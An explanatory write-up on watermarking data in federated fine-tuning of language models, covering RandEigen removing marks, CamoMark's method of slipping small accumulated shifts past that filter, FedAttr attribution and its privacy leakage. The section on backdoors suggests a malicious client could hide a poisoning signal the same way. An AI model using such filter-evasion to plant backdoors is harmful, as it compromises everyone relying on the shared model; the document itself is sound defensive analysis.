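When the server in the 2025 experiments combined the clients' updates with RandEigen instead of averaging them, the test no longer detected the watermark. The p-values for the two larger models rose to between 0.23 and 0.61. On web text, the test did not detect the watermark even when nine of the 30 clients marked their text.

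In the first round, with two marking clients, RandEigen let through only 3.5% of their updates, averaged over the model's layers. About half of the updates it removed came from clean clients. Losing those clean updates does little harm when there are two marking clients, but with nine, the server would also discard updates from roughly eight of the 21 clean clients.

Marked updates stand out partly because a language model wrote the marked text, while the other clients trained on text written by people. But the watermark alone is enough to make the updates stand out. When every client trained on machine-written text, RandEigen still removed 99% of the updates from clients using a watermark of normal strength. With a much weaker watermark, 22% of these updates got past RandEigen, but the test could not detect the trace afterwards.

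If the hospitals adopted RandEigen to keep out backdoors, it would also remove the publisher's evidence, even without a malicious server.

### Why some filters leave the marks detectable

The 2025 paper concludes that a filtering server can remove the trace in every set-up where it would otherwise be detectable, but RandEigen was the only robust aggregation rule it tested. In October 2026, the same team, Huang and colleagues, tested two older strong rules, Filtering and No-Regret, and the trace survived both.

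The table gives p-values for an ordinary green-list watermark under four aggregation rules. The last column shows CamoMark, a method designed to survive RandEigen. Thirty clients fine-tuned the model on instructions and answers with LoRA adapters, and two of them marked their data, each with its own key. Each of the two tested for its own mark, so a single test covered only 3.3% of the training data.

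| Model | Averaging | Filtering | No-Regret | RandEigen | CamoMark with RandEigen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 410 million weights | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.0009 | 0.0003 | 0.41 | 0.017 |
| Qwen, 600 million weights | $9 \times 10^{-60}$ | $5 \times 10^{-27}$ | $6 \times 10^{-43}$ | 0.39 | 0.018 |
| LLaMA, 1 billion weights | $1 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0.002 | 0.00009 | 0.82 | 0.004 |

Filtering and No-Regret have strong theoretical guarantees, but they need too much memory to process a large model in one piece. According to the 2025 paper, a server has to split each layer into chunks of about 1,000 values and filter each chunk separately. An adapter with 16,777,216 values would have about 16,800 chunks. Each chunk can add its own small error, so the bound for the whole adapter can be about 130 times looser, which is the square root of the number of chunks. RandEigen can usually process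 a whole layer at once, although the researchers had to split the largest layers into 8 or 16 parts.

The two papers are therefore consistent. Together, they show that a server can remove ordinary watermarks with a filter whose guarantee holds at the model's actual size, but that some filters that are strong in theory do not remove them.

### How CamoMark gets past the filter

CamoMark relies on a signal that is too small to stand out in any one round but adds up over many. Suppose the clients' updates vary along some direction with a standard deviation of 1, and two of 30 clients shift theirs by 0.5 in every round. Each client's shift is well within the normal range. Together, the two shifts move the average by 0.033 per round, much less than its random variation of about 0.18. Over 300 rounds, the shifts in the average add up to 10, while the random variation partly cancels out and grows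 only to about 3.2.

The marking client slightly adjusts the numbers that represent the words of its text inside the model, until training on them produces an update similar to one from clean data. It leaves the words themselves unchanged, because changing them would damage the watermark. A second constraint keeps the adjusted numbers close to the originals, so the model still learns to favour the green tokens.

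The client can't see the other clients' updates, so it estimates what a clean update looks like by training a second copy of the model on its own unmarked data. Without the second copy, the marked updates got past RandEigen more often until about round 50, then less often, and the final test did not detect the watermark.

Huang and colleagues tried a simpler method, which mixed each marked update with a clean one in fixed proportions. It worked for Qwen on instruction data, where it gave a lower p-value than CamoMark, but failed in the other five combinations of model and dataset.

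### How strong the evidence is

With RandEigen running, CamoMark's p-values were below 0.05 in all six combinations, and the highest was 0.046. These results would justify further investigation but not an accusation. Qwen's p-value was 0.018, and a publisher that tested 50 unrelated models at that threshold would expect about one false alarm.

Each figure is also the median, and therefore the average, of two clients' results. Huang and colleagues report that one client reached a p-value of $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$ with Qwen on instructions. If the median of 0.018 comes from the same run, the other client's p-value was about 0.036. The same watermark can evidently work much better for one client than another.

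CamoMark's lowest p-value, $5 \times 10^{-11}$, also comes from Qwen, with four of the 30 clients marking 13.3% of the data. These four clients shared their keys and tested all their text together. Pooling accounts for much of the improvement, since a joint test with only two marking clients already gave $5 \times 10^{-7}$. More marked data didn't always help. Pythia's p-value in joint tests rose from 0.0008 with two marking clients to 0.10 with three, then fell to 0.025 with four.

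Huang and colleagues also tried to remove the mark after training by fine-tuning the models further on clean data, pruning 20% or 40% of the weights, or using distillation. When each client tested alone, the p-value rose above 0.05 in 21 of 54 tests. Most of these failures involved Pythia, the smallest model, or LLaMA trained on web text, where the mark was already weak. Distillation damaged the mark least, with one failure in six. When the two clients tested together, the mark remained detectable in all 54 tests.

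CamoMark had little effect on measures of quality except Qwen's accuracy on exam questions, which was 34.9% after ordinary training on instructions and 27.9% with CamoMark and RandEigen. The researchers attribute the drop to RandEigen discarding useful updates, but that can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy was 33.2% with RandEigen and an ordinary watermark.

### When clients' data differ

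In most of these tests, all clients drew their data from the same source. Real hospitals' updates would vary more, which would make a hidden signal harder to find. Huang and colleagues simulated this variation by giving clients different mixtures of instructions and web text. The server mixed each update with its nearest neighbours and then applied Multi-Krum. CamoMark's p-value for Pythia was 0.01 when the clients' mixtures were similar and 0.00009 when they were very different.

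The ordinary watermark was undetectable in all of these tests, with p-values from 0.28 to 0.54. This is surprising because Multi-Krum has a much weaker guarantee than Filtering and No-Regret, which both left the ordinary watermark detectable. A rule's theoretical strength therefore does not reliably predict whether it will remove a particular watermark.

With such varied data, RandEigen rejected every client's update in some rounds, so the model learned nothing. A server operator who wanted to remove watermarks from the hospitals' model might not be able to use RandEigen.

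### What this implies for backdoors

Lee and colleagues warn that an attack might achieve a harmful goal without moving the average much in any single step. CamoMark shows that a signal of this kind can get past RandEigen, though CamoMark itself isn't an attack. This suggests that a malicious client could hide a backdoor in a similar way, but neither team tested that.

A backdoor would probably be harder to hide than a watermark. The publisher's test can detect a shift from 25% to 26.5% because it pools thousands of predictions, but a backdoor that worked on only an extra 1.5% of triggered questions would be of little use to an attacker. A useful backdoor needs a large effect on a few inputs, and the updates that produce this effect may stand out more. But an attacker can build up the effect over many rounds, so the hospitals should not treat RandEigen's acceptance of an update as proof that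 the update is harmless. They would still need to test the finished model.

### Finding out which client used the marked data

A positive test on the shared model shows that someone trained on the publisher's articles, but not which hospital did. If the hospitals use secure aggregation, the server can't examine their updates one by one. This also prevents it from running RandEigen, so the trace should survive.

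*FedAttr* (Zhang, Guo and Huang, 2026) proposes a way to identify the client using only sums of updates. The method assumes the clients follow the protocol and don't try to disguise their updates. It runs three steps for each client in each round.

**Estimating the update.** The server requests the sum for a random group that includes the client and the sum for a random group that doesn't, and subtracts the second from the first. Suppose hospitals A, B, C and D change a weight by 5, 2, 3 and 1. The sum for A, B and C is 10, and the sum for C and D is 4. The difference is 6, close to A's true change of 5. Over many random groups, the other hospitals' changes cancel out on average. By default, the server averages five sums of each kind:

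$$\hat{\Delta}_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} S(U_m) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} S(V_m)$$

Here $S$ is the sum of a group's updates, each group $U_m$ contains client $i$ and $N$ others, and each group $V_m$ contains $N$ clients other than $i$. With ten clients and $N = M = 5$, the error in the estimate is about as large as the normal differences between clients.

**Comparing with the shared model.** The server sends the estimate to the publisher, who adds it to the current shared model and runs the watermark test. The publisher also tests the shared model alone and subtracts that score, because the shared model has already learned the watermark from earlier rounds. If the shared model scores 6 alone, 9.5 with A's estimated update and 6.3 with B's, both hospitals appear to have trained on the watermarked data before the subtraction. Subtracting 6 leaves 3.5 for A and 0.3 for B.

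**Combining the rounds.** The publisher adds up a client's scores $z_i^{(t)}$ over *T* rounds and divides by the square root of *T*:

$$Z_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_i^{(t)}$$

If the scores stayed the same for five rounds, A would reach 7.8 and B 0.7. The publisher accuses any client that reaches 4.

### How well the identification works

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with LoRA across ten clients for five rounds. Three of the clients had marked text in 20% of their data. One type of mark was a green-list watermark, and the other was invented facts about made-up brands. FedAttr flagged all three marked clients and no clean ones, with both types of mark and two ways of combining the adapters.

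Scoring the clients' exact updates without subtracting the shared model's score wrongly flagged 57% of clean clients with standard adapter averaging and 67% to 71% with FLoRA. Subtracting that score therefore matters more than having the exact updates.

The perfect score comes from three runs per setting, with 84 classifications of clean clients in total, so the false-positive rate could still be a few percent. With two sums of each kind instead of five, FedAttr wrongly flagged 29% of clean clients. When the clients' data differed greatly, it identified only 67% of the marked clients after five rounds, but all of them after ten. In the setting with the most uneven data, it also wrongly flagged 11% of clean clients.

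The fixed threshold of 4 could lead to false accusations in long training runs. The average score of clean clients stayed within 1.2 of zero in each round. If a clean client scored 1.2 every time, its total would pass 4 in the twelfth round. The paper's guarantee requires a threshold above $1.2\sqrt{T}$, so it no longer applies from that round on. No clean client was accused in tests of up to 20 rounds, but the hospitals would do better to agree on a threshold that rises with the number of rounds.

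### What FedAttr reveals about the hospitals

FedAttr works by estimating what secure aggregation is meant to hide. Zhang and colleagues limit how much one estimate can reveal about a client's update, measured as mutual information:

$$I \leq \frac{d^*}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{1}{aN}\right) + \frac{C d^*}{aN}, \qquad a = \frac{1}{M}\left(1 - \frac{N}{K-1}\right)$$

*K* is the number of clients, $d^*$ is the number of independent directions in which updates vary, and *C* is a constant that depends on how far the updates depart from a normal distribution. The paper summarises the leakage as proportional to $d^*/N$, which suggests that larger groups make it small, but a federation of ten can't form large groups. With the default settings, $aN$ is only 0.44, and the first term allows 0.85 bits per direction in each round. For an ordinary sum over all ten hospitals, it would be about 0.08 bits.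 Requesting more sums makes the estimate more accurate but also raises the limit, to 1.2 bits with ten sums of each kind.

The bound also assumes that all clients draw their data from the same distribution, which is unlikely for hospitals. More importantly, it covers only a single estimate that the server passes to the publisher, while the server sees every sum used to compute the estimates.

Those sums can reveal the updates exactly. Suppose three hospitals change a weight by 5, 2 and 3, and the server learns only that the pairs sum to 7, 8 and 5. Adding these sums and dividing by two gives the total, 10. Subtracting each pair's sum from 10 then gives the three changes. FedAttr requests 100 sums in each of five rounds to learn about ten clients. Each round therefore gives 100 equations with ten unknowns for each weight, which are almost certainly enough to calculate every client's update.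 The rule that each sum must include at least five clients doesn't prevent this.

With ten hospitals, FedAttr would therefore give the server nearly everything that secure aggregation is meant to hide, including the traces of patients' records that updates contain. The publisher, an outsider, would also receive a rough estimate of every hospital's update in every round. The hospitals could prevent both disclosures by refusing to take part in more than one sum per round, but then FedAttr would not work.

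If the publisher supplies the articles to each hospital separately, a simpler option is to mark each hospital's copy with a different key and test the finished model for each key. In Huang and colleagues' experiments with averaging, clients with different keys could each detect their own mark in the shared model, which suggests that this is feasible. This method requires no extra sums and reveals nothing about individual updates. A positive test would identify which hospital's copy was used for training, but it could not rule out that the hospital had passed its copy to another.
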